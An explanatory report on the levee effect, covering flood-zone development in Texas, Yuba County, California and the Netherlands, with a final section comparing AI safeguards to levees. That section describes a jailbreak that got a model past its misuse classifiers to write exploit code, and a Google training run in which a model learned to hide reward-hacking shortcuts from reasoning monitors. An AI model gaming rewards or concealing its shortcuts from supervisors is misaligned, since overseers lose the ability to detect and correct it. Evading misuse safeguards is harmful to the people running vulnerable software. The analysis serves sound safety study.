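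A 2026 study compared more than 77,000 Texas houses within 50 metres of a flood-zone boundary that had not moved between 2014 and 2021. In coastal counties, assessed values were about the same on both sides. In inland counties, similar houses were assessed at about 2% more inside the flood zone, probably because the rules make new houses there scarce or expensive. These are tax assessors' valuations, and buyers may have paid different prices.

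Houses just inside the line were also two to five years older, which suggests that the rules had diverted some newer building to the other side. Those newer houses may not have been much safer there. In the coastal sample, the modelled chance of at least 15 centimetres of water within 30 years averaged 18% inside the line and 14% outside. Across all the coastal houses, including those far from a boundary, the figures were 35% and 9%. A rule that moves building far from the water therefore does much more good than one that moves it just outside the line. The Association of State Floodplain Managers' *How the ‘Safe Development Paradox’ Shapes Risky Floodplain Growth* reports that as much as 24% of American development lies within 250 metres of a 100-year floodplain, though many towns would be near rivers regardless of the rules.

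None of these estimates describes building behind an accredited levee, where the federal building rules end just as the land becomes more attractive.

### Houses that paid for a levee in Yuba County

Yuba County, north of Sacramento, gave up a firm limit on building to pay for levees. A 1997 flood destroyed 180 homes and businesses in the south of the county and damaged another 480 buildings. The county already had a plan for 11,740 homes in the same flood zone, at Plumas Lake. CP&DR's *Plumas Lake*, an article in a California planning publication, describes what happened next.

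In 2003 builders agreed to advance $28 million for levee repairs in return for permission to build. By 2005 the estimated cost had reached $110 million, and the builders accepted a fee of $29,345 per house. The state's Reclamation Board, which oversaw the levees, capped new houses at 800 that year and 700 the next. Then the estimate rose to $230 million. The levee authority needed at least $135 million from the builders, or the fees from about 4,600 houses at the 2005 rate. Building that many at 700 a year would have taken more than six years. In 2006 the board lifted the cap so that the money would come in faster.

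The authority's lawyer, Scott Shapiro, argued that a small number of new residents would face a short period of danger so that everyone could be safe sooner. The builders also agreed to tell buyers about the flood risk and to provide every new owner with flood insurance. Shapiro's argument is reasonable, but it covers only the years before the levee was finished, and the new houses would still be there afterwards.

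A rough calculation gives some support to both sides. The area had flooded in 1955, 1986 and 1997, or about once every 17 years. At that rate, an average of about 150 of the 2,600 houses already standing at Plumas Lake would flood each year. If the repaired levee held back the 200-year flood, that average would fall by more than half, to about 59, even with all 11,740 planned houses built. But a flood that got through would reach four and a half times as many houses.

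In *The levee effect revisited*, Hutton, Tobin and Montz (2019) traced Yuba County's growth from 1980 to 2015. They attribute it to population pressure, the recertification of the levees, and the end of compulsory flood insurance. They found that some communities were built in anticipation of the better levees and now depend on them completely. People moved in expecting a levee, as in Kydland and Prescott's example, but in Yuba County their fees also helped pay for it.

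### California's 200-year rule

Under laws California passed in 2007, a city or county in the Central Valley may approve most new urban building in a flood hazard zone only if it finds that the area is protected against the 200-year flood or that the local levee agency is making adequate progress towards that standard. Houses can therefore still be built before the levee is ready.

The rule prevents building behind weak levees, but it does not limit how many houses a city may put behind a strong one. This gives a city that wants to grow a reason to raise its levee, and money from new houses can help pay for the work. If those houses double the damage per flood, they cancel the gain from raising a 100-year levee to the new standard.

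Cohen, Salgado and colleagues (2026) find in *The Future of Floodplains* that flood exposure is still rising across California despite the 200-year standard and other state policies. This is weak evidence against the standard, which covers only part of the state and was never meant to stop growth behind good levees. They also report that local governments apply state policy unevenly, and that places with weaker controls approve building in hazardous areas. Enforcement is hard to coordinate because more than 1,300 local agencies share responsibility for managing floods, by one estimate in Legislative Analyst's Office (2017). Cohen and colleagues found better results in Merced and the Antelope Valley, which steer growth away from floodplains.

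### Limits that remain after the levee

Under England's planning policy, councils have long been expected to steer new building towards land with the lowest flood risk. Under the policy's sequential test, a council should refuse a site at risk of flooding if a suitable site at lower risk is reasonably available. If there is no such site, many kinds of building must also pass an exception test, which requires that the benefits to the community outweigh the flood risk and that the development be safe for its lifetime without making floods worse elsewhere.

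The river and coastal flood zones that councils use for this test do not account for flood defences, so a new embankment does not take the land behind it out of the high-risk zone, whereas accreditation of a levee does in the United States. But councils apply the test themselves, and they can often grant permission even if the Environment Agency, the government's adviser on floods, objects. They also have some freedom to decide how far to look for a safer site, and a riverside council that searches only within its own boundaries may not find one.

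Chang and Hsu (2025), in *Levee Effect and Urban Development under Climate Change*, simulated how limits on development would affect flood damage in Wugu, a low-lying district near Taipei, Taiwan. Wugu's 6-metre levee holds back only the 20-year flood, and the government plans to raise it to the 200-year standard. Chang and Hsu projected land use to 2035 with levees of 6 and 10 metres. In a simulated flood from 650 millimetres of rain in a day, unrestricted building greatly increased the potential damage, while limits on development reduced it.

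Chang and Hsu used the extent of flooding to help decide where their model placed new buildings, so the levee effect was partly an assumption of the model. Their simulated developers also obey the limits on building. Real developers in Wugu already need approval from the municipality, and the simulation cannot predict how often officials would refuse it.

### The case against limits

California has a severe housing shortage, and the cheapest land left is often land that floods. Cohen and colleagues write that wealthy cities and suburbs have restricted denser building, which pushes new homes outwards, sometimes onto floodplains. Limiting building on floodplains would raise rents further unless those cities allowed more building on safer ground. In their summary for LSE Business Review (2023), Ostriker and Russo likewise write that new construction is "sorely needed" and that flood zoning has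 to balance what people value about a place against the risk.

Living on riverside land can be worth the risk. A building ban would keep out the Ferrybank family that gains $2,000 a year by living behind the levee. The loss from a ban could be much larger in a city such as Sacramento, whose downtown even Pinter would protect.

Limits can also be unfair. Someone who bought a field before the limit may lose most of its value, while the owner of the house next door may gain because fewer houses will compete with it. Tenants and newcomers pay more for housing. In the Coastal Barrier areas, household income rose by 19% relative to the controls, rents rose by 6% relative to income, and the share of Black residents fell by 29%. Existing residents also lose if a limit cuts off the fees that would have repaired their levee, as it might have done in Yuba County.

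### Which remedy suits which land

The evidence favours withdrawing public money from nearly empty land before anyone builds there. The 83% reduction on the coast is far larger than the 7% after the disclosure laws or the 9% under Florida's building rules. Part of the difference must come from the land, since Congress picked places with few roads and few residents to object. The same policy would probably do less on the edge of a growing city, where a local government could afford to replace the federal money. The policy also needs safer land nearby where the houses can be built instead. For Ferrybank, the equivalent would be to decide, before anyone builds on the water meadow, not to extend the levee, the sewers or public disaster aid to it.

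Where people already live behind a levee, it is too late to prevent building. Building standards would help there only if they still applied after the levee was accredited, and raising a house above ten feet of water may cost too much. A refuge on an upper floor would be cheaper and could save lives, but it would not protect the ground floor from flooding.

For land that is valuable but dangerous, a charge based on the remaining risk seems better than a ban. Suppose the owner of each new house on Ferrybank's lowest street had to pay $1,000 a year, the average annual flood loss per house. The family that values living by the river at $3,000 a year would still move there, but one that values it at $500 would not. At an interest rate of 5%, buyers would also offer about $20,000 less for the house, so the developer would bear some of the cost. Compulsory flood insurance at a fair price would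 have a similar effect, but insurance is voluntary behind an accredited levee.

Warnings cost little, so they can be used alongside any of these measures. They matter most where a buyer can choose between a dangerous house and a safer one. They are a poor substitute for limits on building when the buyer has no affordable alternative or expects the public to pay for flood damage. No study has yet compared warnings, limits and charges behind similar levees. England and the United States would be useful to compare first because they treat land behind a new defence so differently.

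## The Dutch flood standards and their limit on individual risk

The Netherlands relies mainly on strong dikes (levees) rather than on limits to building behind them. It sets the required strength of each dike based on the harm a flood there would do. About 9 million people live on land that could flood, and the country earns about 70% of its GDP there, according to the infrastructure ministry's letter to parliament, *Brief van de minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2023).

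Dutch engineers had traditionally built dikes to hold the highest flood on record. On 1 February 1953 a storm surge rose far above that record. It broke the dikes in 67 places, demolished about 9,000 buildings and killed more than 1,800 people. The government appointed the Delta Commission, which asked mathematicians in Amsterdam how high the dikes should be. Van Dantzig (1956) set out their answer in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*.

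### How high to build a dike

Each metre added to a dike costs about the same, but it prevents less damage than the metre below it. The best height is the one at which a little more would cost exactly as much as the future losses it prevents. In its simplest form, the calculation is

X = (1/a) × ln[a p₀ V / (r k)].

X is the number of metres to add, p₀ is the yearly chance that the sea tops the existing dike, V is the loss if it does, and k is the cost per metre. The rate r is the interest rate minus the country's growth rate, because interest reduces the present value of future losses, while growth makes those losses larger. The constant a measures how quickly high water becomes rarer with height. Based on tide records from Hook of Holland, near Rotterdam, a is about 2.6, so every extra 27 centimetres of height halves the chance of a flood.

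Van Dantzig's most cautious figures describe a 4.25-metre dike that the sea has a 0.38% chance of topping each year. The dike protects property worth 10 billion guilders, a figure Van Dantzig doubled to allow for deaths and other losses that have no price. Each metre costs 42 million guilders, and r is 2%.

| Height of dike | Average yearly loss (guilders) | Present value of the losses that the last metre prevents (guilders) |
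|---|---|---|
| 4.25 m | 76 million | |
| 5.25 m | 5.6 million | 3.5 billion |
| 6.25 m | 0.42 million | 261 million |
| 7.25 m | 0.03 million | 19 million |

Each of the first two metres of added height is easily worth its 42 million guilders, but the third is not. The formula gives an increase of 2.1 metres, to 6.35 metres, leaving a yearly flood chance of about 1 in 62,000. Van Dantzig's full version also allowed for the land sinking by a metre a century relative to the sea, and gave 6.73 metres. With less pessimistic figures, about 6 metres was enough.

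Van Dantzig admitted that the doubling to account for deaths was close to arbitrary. The paper puts the implied price at about 100,000 guilders for each person who died in 1953 and calls that far too high for a general rule. But dividing the flood's material losses of 1.5 to 2 billion guilders by 1,800 deaths gives about a million guilders per death. Van Dantzig thought the authorities, not scientists, should choose the factor. Even a large error in it would have changed the dike's height only slightly, since doubling V adds 27 centimetres.

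The Delta Commission calculated an optimal flood probability of 8 in a million a year for Central Holland, the richest and most crowded area, according to PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency. It recommended a standard of 1 in 10,000 because the estimates were uncertain and it assumed that the dikes would have strength to spare. The standard was the yearly chance that the water would exceed the level the dikes had to hold safely, not the chance of a flood.

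### A limit for each person

A cost-benefit calculation can leave people badly protected if there are few of them and their property is cheap. Since 2017 Dutch law has therefore set a minimum for everyone behind the primary defences, the ones along the sea, the big rivers and the large lakes. By 2050 nobody there should face a yearly chance of more than 1 in 100,000 of dying in a flood. The Expertise Network for Flood Protection's *Fundamentals of Flood Protection* (2016), the official account of the standards, gives the formula:

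individual risk = flood probability × mortality × (1 − share evacuated).

Mortality is the share of people still in the area who die when it floods. Suppose that it is 1% and that half the population leaves in time. The flood probability can then be at most

0.00001 / (0.01 × 0.5) = 0.002,

or 1 in 500 a year. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Mortality | Nobody evacuated | Half evacuated | 90% evacuated |
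|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (small, deep polders) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% (large, deep polders) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.1% (shallow polders) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10 |

Small, deep polders (low land enclosed by dikes) are the most dangerous because they fill quickly. The law's designers calculated the average mortality in each postcode area and based each dike's standard on the most dangerous area it protects. They estimated the share of people who would be evacuated from several scenarios, always including a flood without warning. These shares are lowest along the crowded coast. They may still be too high if Dutch residents are slow to leave because of the low concern about flooding that surveys find among them.

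The 2017 law also expressed the standards as probabilities of flooding instead of water levels. A dike that is high enough can now fail the standard if it is likely to slide or leak at a lower water level. The old rating of New Orleans's walls did not test for such failures.

### Stricter standards for costly or deadly floods

The law divides the primary defences into dike segments, and the individual limit determines the standard for only about a third of them. For most of the others, a cost-benefit analysis developed from Van Dantzig's gives a lower allowable flood probability, and the stricter figure applies. The analysis values a death at €6.7 million and adds €12,500 for each person whose home area floods, to cover lost mementoes and the trouble of evacuating.

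The government then considered the chance of many deaths in one flood, which people tend to regard as worse than the same number of deaths spread over many years. For this reason, it tightened the standard for six segments in the southwest, including some that protect Rotterdam and Dordrecht. The Expertise Network estimates that if every dike in the country met its standard, the yearly chance of a flood that kills at least 10,000 people would be about 1 in 100,000.

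The resulting standards range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000,000 a year. In the old Central Holland area, they range from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 30,000. A standard of 1 in 3,000 is not necessarily weaker than the former 1 in 10,000, because the old figure was the probability of a water level and the new ones are probabilities of a flood. The Expertise Network considers the new rules stricter in practice for almost all segments.

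### Controlling the levee effect or paying for it

The individual limit doesn't change when more people move in behind a dike. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter, explains why using the example of a car with a dangerous defect. If the defect gives each owner a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying each year, a thousand cars cause one death a century on average and ten million cause a hundred deaths a year, but each owner's risk is the same. Crowding affects the standard a dike needs to meet the limit only indirectly, for instance if blocked roads keep people from evacuating. If the evacuated share in the 1 in 500 example fell from 50% to 20%, the dike would have to meet a standard of 1 in 800.

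The cost-benefit part does become stricter as a town grows. Suppose a metre of levee costs Ferrybank $5 million, the interest rate is 5%, and each extra 27 centimetres of height halves the chance of a flood, as at Hook of Holland. When the town has 400 houses, a flood that tops the levee costs $40 million, and the best flood probability is about 1 in 420. The individual limit of 1 in 500 is stricter, so it applies. When the town has 1,200 houses, the flood costs $120 million and the best probability is about 1 in 1,250. The levee must then be 35 centimetres higher, which costs $1.8 million, or about $2,200 for each of the 800 new houses.

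The town has tripled, but its average loss has risen only from $80,000 to $96,000 a year. A levee kept to this standard could hardly backfire. But a flood that gets through now costs three times as much as before. The rule controls the average loss but does not cap the loss from a single flood, and it helps finance the growth in exposure.

The way the Dutch split the cost of strengthening dikes adds to the problem. For most primary dikes, the national government pays half, all the regional water authorities together pay 40%, and the authority that manages the dike pays 10%. Municipalities draw up the zoning plans, so a council that approves a new district adds to a bill that people elsewhere mostly pay, much as at Natomas. In Yuba County, by contrast, the builders helped pay for the levee.

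Van Dantzig's original plan restored the dike to the same flood probability after each round of work, even though the wealth behind it kept growing. Eijgenraam showed in *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* that the expected yearly loss should be held roughly steady instead, so the flood probability has to fall as an area gets richer. On Van Dantzig's figures, growth of 2% a year would require raising the dike by about 0.8 centimetres a year, on top of the height needed to offset sinking land and rising seas.

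A coastal dike can keep pace with a moderate levee effect with little extra height. If new protection added 1% a year to the growth of property, about the upper bound that Haer and colleagues used for population, raising the dike by another 0.4 centimetres a year would hold average losses steady, although the worst flood would still become more destructive every year.

The 2017 standards include the population and economic growth that planners expected by 2050, and the government reviews them every twelve years. Growth the planners foresaw doesn't lead to a stricter standard, because the current one already includes it. Before Katrina, planners in New Orleans also planned protection for future residents.

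The Expertise Network accepts that preventing growth in the consequences of floods "could prove wise" in the long term, but argues that reducing the probability of flooding is almost always the most efficient option in the Netherlands. This argument is strong where cities already stand behind the dikes, but weaker for an empty polder, where new houses could be built somewhere else instead of being protected.

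### Most segments do not yet meet the standard

The Dutch government inspectorate's latest national assessment, *Landelijk beeld van de staat van de primaire waterkeringen* (Inspectie Leefomgeving en Transport, 2023), reported that 38% of the 237 segments met the legal standard at the end of 2022. Another 36% fell short, and 26% fell well short.

These figures make the dikes sound worse than they are. A segment may be many kilometres long, and one weak point is enough to make all of it fall short of its standard. The standards are also set for what the country will need in 2050. Some of the calculated flood probabilities were higher than the dikes' managers expected, partly because the calculations relied on cautious assumptions. A segment can also fall short while everyone behind it is within the limit on individual risk. If its cost-benefit standard is 1 in 10,000 and its actual flood probability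 is 1 in 2,000, it falls short, even though the limit on individual risk might require only 1 in 500.

Still, the repairs are behind schedule and short of money. In 2023 the ministry estimated that nearly 2,000 of the 3,500 kilometres of primary defences needed work. The work would probably cost between €15.7 billion and €32.9 billion, with an average estimate of about €24 billion. The government and the water authorities had agreed to contribute about €12.6 billion by 2050, roughly half the average estimate.

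The Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Brief van de minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2026), a January letter, put the total at 1,400 kilometres, of which 230 met the standard after ten years of work. To finish by 2050, the programme would have to strengthen about 49 kilometres a year, more than twice its pace so far. The minister reported that costs were rising faster than inflation and that projects had missed some milestones, and announced new agreements on planning and sharing risks.

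*Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports a still larger demand from Co Verdaas, the official who oversees the national Delta Programme. He wants spending on flood defences, fresh water and climate adaptation to rise from about 1% of GDP, or just over €11 billion a year, to at least 2%. Verdaas said that even then the country could not prevent all the damage from climate change.

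### Weaker standards for some dikes

A standard tied to consequences can also become weaker. The first twelve-year review identified 36 segments whose standards the government could consider changing. In January 2026 the minister announced firm plans for 11 of them, all of which would get a less strict standard. The permitted flood probability would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 on the Wadden island of Schiermonnikoog, and from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 100 on one segment on Terschelling.

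The main reasons were that planners had underestimated how many people could reach a safe, dry place in time, and that newer simulations showed less deadly floods in some areas. The table of mortality and evacuation shows how much the first reason can matter. With 1% mortality, raising the evacuated share from 0% to 90% changes the permitted probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the same change as on Schiermonnikoog.

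In an answer recorded by the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of parliament, the government said it was keeping the 1 in 100,000 limit and changing only the dike standards that follow from it. It also gave the shortage of money as a reason to spend efficiently. Officials in the north wanted a separate standard for the islands, but the minister refused so as to treat the whole country alike. In June 2026 the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat was still responding to two parliamentary motions on the dispute.

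The new figures may be right, since each island has enough places to shelter, according to its safety plan. But shelter protects people, not their houses, and a dike that only just meets a 1 in 100 standard leaves a 26% chance of a flood over 30 years, compared with 3% at 1 in 1,000. The evacuated share is also the easiest term in the formula to adjust when money is short, and nobody can fully check it before a flood.

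### Building on low land

Recent Dutch policy gives more weight to where people build, though it still depends on dikes. After a review, Deltaprogramma (2026) concluded that the country could not continue on its present course, and listed house building among the growing pressures on space. The resulting plan for 2027 calls for adapting land use from now on and reserving room along all the large waters for future dike strengthening (Deltaprogramma, 2026). In June 2026 the government also told parliament about its use of water and soil conditions as a guiding principle in its national spatial strategy.

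A reserved strip keeps houses off the land that a wider dike will need, which makes later strengthening cheaper. It doesn't limit how many houses are built in the polder beyond the strip. A guiding principle could limit that number, but only if it leads officials to refuse houses they would otherwise have approved.

### What other countries could copy

The individual-risk formula is the easiest part to copy. It needs a flood probability that includes breaches, a simulation of how deep and how fast the water would rise, and an estimate of how many people would leave. About a quarter of New Orleans's residents stayed for Katrina, and roughly 1% of those who stayed died. If the city's present defences let in one flood in 100 years and people behaved as they did then, the individual risk would be

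0.01 × 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.000025,

or 1 in 40,000, two and a half times the Dutch limit. This says more about a resident's danger than the US 1% line does, since that line would be the same if everyone stayed.

The cost-benefit method can also be used outside the Netherlands. In *Impacts of Antarctic fast dynamics on sea-level projections and coastal flood defense*, Wong, Bakker and Keller (2016) applied a simple version to one ring of levees in New Orleans as a teaching exercise. It showed how the method fails if planners leave out a hazard. If emissions are high, rapid melting in Antarctica could add 21 to 74 centimetres to sea-level rise this century, and a levee designed without allowing for this would fall well short of its target. By Van Dantzig's figures, that much extra rise would make a flood at Hook of Holland about two to seven times as likely.

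Planners elsewhere would also need to account for the levee effect. *A flood damage allowance framework for coastal protection with deep uncertainty* (Rasmussen, Buchanan and colleagues, 2019) calculates how high defences in Manhattan must be to keep average yearly damage constant as the sea rises. It assumes a "frozen city" whose people and buildings stay as they are. If the defences attracted more building, a height chosen this way would be too low.

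Few countries could copy the Dutch budget. The €24 billion comes to only about €2,700 for each of the 9 million people on land that could flood, because so many of them share the same dikes. On Sny Island, where farm buildings are scattered, giving each person the same protection could cost far more per head than the property is worth. The Dutch also have regional water authorities that date from the Middle Ages, with elected boards and the power to tax. A small American levee district may have neither the income nor the engineers to keep a levee at a 1-in-1,000 standard.

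Countries with short flood records should be wary of very small probabilities. Even the Dutch have only about a century of measurements, so their estimate of the 1 in 10,000 water level is an extrapolation. A calculation that individual risk is within a limit of 1 in 100,000 is no more certain than the flood probability used in it.

Other countries should be most cautious about adopting the Dutch way of dividing the costs. A government could use the same standards but charge builders for the extra levee strength that their houses require. In Ferrybank, that would be about $2,200 a house, much less than Yuba County's fee of $29,345. The charge would stop the public from subsidising growth behind the levee, but it would be too small to deter many buyers. To limit the damage from its worst flood, a country would also have to limit building.

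## Whether AI safeguards widen use and worsen failures

Comparing AI safeguards to levees raises the same questions as the levee effect: whether exposure grows after a safeguard is introduced, whether the safeguard causes that growth, and whether failures then do more damage.

### From 50 organisations to the general public

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a group of organisations that defend or run critical software, because the model was so good at hacking. Anthropic hoped to offer a model of that class to everyone once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. By early June the group had grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public.

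The main new safeguards were classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for dangerous requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published three days after the launch, described the model as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Access had therefore grown greatly in about two months. But that figure probably counts everyone with access, and many of them will not have used the model in its first three days. Exposure also depends on what people let a model do. Stripe, a payments company, reported that in early testing Fable 5 made a change across a 50-million-line codebase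 in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months. A mistake in one such job could matter more than mistakes in many short chats.

### One model with and without safeguards

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 on the same day as Fable 5. The two versions have the same underlying model and the same price, but Mythos 5 has some of the safeguards lifted and went only to approved organisations. Levee researchers usually have less closely matched cases to compare. Neither capability nor price can explain why the public got only Fable 5, so the difference in access came from the safeguards.

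The classifiers probably had much less to do with how heavily people used Fable 5 once they had access. It was the most capable model Anthropic had offered to the public, and it cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview. Subscribers could use it for the first two weeks at no extra charge. Any of these would have increased use even if nobody had heard of the classifiers.

For an ordinary customer, the safeguards make the product slightly worse. They sometimes block harmless requests, and Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks. The reviewer in ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* had been careful about what to use Fable 5 for because it was "ingesting history". So a safeguard can make it possible to release a model to the public and still make some people reluctant to use it.

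Access grew from 50 organisations to 200 before the public release, and that growth depended on choosing the users instead of restricting the model. Access can therefore widen without classifiers, though hardly to hundreds of millions of people.

Competition also complicates the estimate. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had not released Fable 5, some of its users would soon have found a similar model elsewhere, much as some of Ferrybank's builders would otherwise have built in Millham. The release would then have increased the total use of powerful AI by less than Fable 5's own usage. It could even have reduced the risk, if the rival model had weaker safeguards.

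### A levee or a building permit

The events of 2026 support two readings. On the first, the safeguards acted like a levee, because they let the public use a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release without them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) stressed that the company took less than three months to go from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version.

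On the second reading, the lack of safeguards held the technology back. It kept models of this class from the public in the spring and again in November. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that the pause would last until the company's filters against misuse improve. Anthropic separately delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

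Both readings can be true. Anthropic had to strengthen its safeguards before it could expand, like a city under California's 200-year rule. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company moved staff from other teams in the month before the launch and doubled the number of people working on the safeguards.

A rule of this kind depends on a reliable test for meeting it, and in June the company ran that test itself, with help from outside testers. *Suspending Fable 5 access*, citing reporting by Axios, says the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The November pause shows that the company will sometimes hold a model back, but not that it chose the right standard in June. The pause also applies only to new models, so people can keep giving more work to those already released.

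### Whom the safeguard protects

A levee can make the people who live behind it complacent because it protects them, but Fable 5's classifiers mainly protect other people from the model's users. The model's refusal to help hackers gives a firm that uses it to keep accounts no good reason to check those accounts less carefully. The release is therefore evidence that safeguards can widen access, but hardly evidence that they make customers careless.

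The announcement's wording could still mislead some customers. Anthropic called Fable 5 a model "made safe for general use". The post makes clear that this refers mostly to misuse, but a customer who reads only the first line might think the model's work is reliable. Some residents of the Stockton subdivision made a similar mistake when they took "Zone X" as a reason not to expect any flood.

Safeguards that catch a model's own mistakes seem more likely to make people careless. Suppose a firm's AI agent pays its invoices and gets 10 payments in every 1,000 wrong. A clerk who checks each payment catches 8 of the 10, so 2 get through. The firm then installs an automatic monitor that catches 9, and the clerk stops checking. Only 1 wrong payment gets through and the clerk has time for other work, so relying on the monitor was reasonable. But if the monitor caught only 7, 3 wrong payments would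 get through and the firm would be worse off than before.

Evidence that people check less when a monitor is running does not by itself show a harmful levee effect, because the monitor may be better at catching mistakes than the people it replaced. Less checking would still be a problem if the mistakes the monitor missed were the expensive ones, or if the firm responded by letting the agent make much larger payments.

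An experiment could test for both kinds of change. Researchers could give three groups the same agent and the same invoices. They would truthfully tell one group that its monitor catches half of all mistakes and another that its monitor catches 99%, and the third group would have no monitor. They would count how many payments people checked and how much money they let the agent move without approval. Price and capability would be identical, so neither could explain a difference between the groups. If people with the weak monitor relaxed as much as those with the strong one, the word "monitored" would be making them less cautious than the monitor's performance justified.

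### Small failures that disappear from view

A safeguard could prevent the small failures that teach users to be careful, as a levee prevents small floods. Worse, the small failures could continue without anyone seeing them.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes an example Google found in one of its training runs. A model in training sometimes takes a shortcut that earns a high score without properly doing the task. Models write out their reasoning before they answer, so supervisors can often detect a shortcut by reading that reasoning. In this run, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

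Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with those signs, then for every 1,000 at the start the figures would be:

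| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 888 | 801 |
| Shortcuts it did not mention | 112 | 459 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,260 |

The total number of shortcuts had grown by about a quarter, and the number of hidden ones had quadrupled. A supervisor who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by about 10%.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the penalty. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the fall. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Google treats the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains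 this policy.

This resembles the faulty rating of New Orleans's walls, which hid an existing weakness. A levee, by contrast, does stop small floods. Not every safeguard hides failures. Fable 5's users get a notice whenever a classifier sends their request to the weaker model, and the 30 days of stored data let Anthropic study attacks that the classifiers missed. But customers may know little about those attacks, so they could grow less alert while the company grows more alert.

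### Lost practice

Doctors who work with AI may lose practice at working without it, as people lose practice at dealing with floods when their street stops flooding. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that after endoscopists began working with AI, they detected precancerous growths in a smaller share of the colonoscopies they performed without it than before. The study compared two periods without assigning anyone at random, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

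The AI in that study pointed out possible growths and was not a safeguard, but the study is relevant because a safeguard can also take over a task that people used to practise. A clerk who stops checking invoices, for example, may be slower to spot a wrong one a year later. Lost skill does harm only when the AI is unavailable or wrong, and an aid that finds enough extra growths the rest of the time could still leave patients better off overall.

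### One flaw in every deployment

Everyone who uses Fable 5 relies on the same model and classifiers, so a jailbreak (a trick that gets past them) that works for one person will probably work for others. Unlike water from a levee breach, which slows as it spreads, a jailbreak does not weaken as people share it.

Researchers at Amazon found one within days of the launch. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals. The company could not reliably check nationality, so it cut off everyone.

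Anthropic said the jailbreak itself mattered little because older and weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The company had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but others could repeat the test, and US government researchers who examined the safeguards agreed that they were extremely strong. If Anthropic is right, the episode shows only how a single discovery could affect an entire deployment, and is not an example of wide use making a failure worse.

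The withdrawal affected every customer at once. The ServeTheHome reviewer's software project was "stopped in its tracks" because the older models were much less accurate at it. Access returned on 1 July, after 19 days. The interruption was probably bearable for most customers because the model had been available for only three days. A firm that had depended on it for two years, and had let its staff's skills fade, would have lost much more. In that respect, wider use makes a failure worse, even if the model is only unavailable.

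With misuse, by contrast, wider access raises the hazard more than the exposure. If a hacker jailbreaks Fable 5, the victims are whoever runs the vulnerable software, and many of them may never have used the model. More customers would mean more people who could attempt an attack, but not more people running the vulnerable software.

### Attackers search for gaps

New users of an AI system can include people who want to break it, whereas new residents behind a levee don't make the river rise. Before the launch, outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and did not find one. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. If the system had a hundred million users and one in every 10,000 spent an hour trying, they would put in 10,000 hours, about ten times as long as the researchers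 did. Only one of them would need to succeed and share the method for others to use it.

Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak. Past attacks are a poor guide to when that will happen, because attackers learn from each other and get better tools. No AI developer can therefore estimate the chance of a future jailbreak from 1,000 hours of unsuccessful attempts in the way that Van Dantzig estimated the chance of extreme water levels from the records at Hook of Holland.

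Anthropic tries to make a partial failure less harmful by leaving a margin. Its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so a jailbreak that gets only slightly past them reaches nothing dangerous. Anthropic puts the Amazon jailbreak in this category. Spare height on a levee has a similar purpose. But the margin annoys customers, and Anthropic wants to block fewer harmless requests. Better classifiers could do that without letting more dangerous requests through. Narrowing the margin without improving the classifiers would be a mistake if use were growing, because the Dutch cost-benefit rule calls for stronger protection as more people come to depend on it.

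### Repairs and withdrawal

AI developers can repair a safeguard much faster than engineers can rebuild a levee. In less than three weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and it could then protect every customer at once. The hurricane project in New Orleans was still unfinished after forty years. A fast repair doesn't guarantee protection against the next technique, however, because the 99% figure applies only to a known one. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

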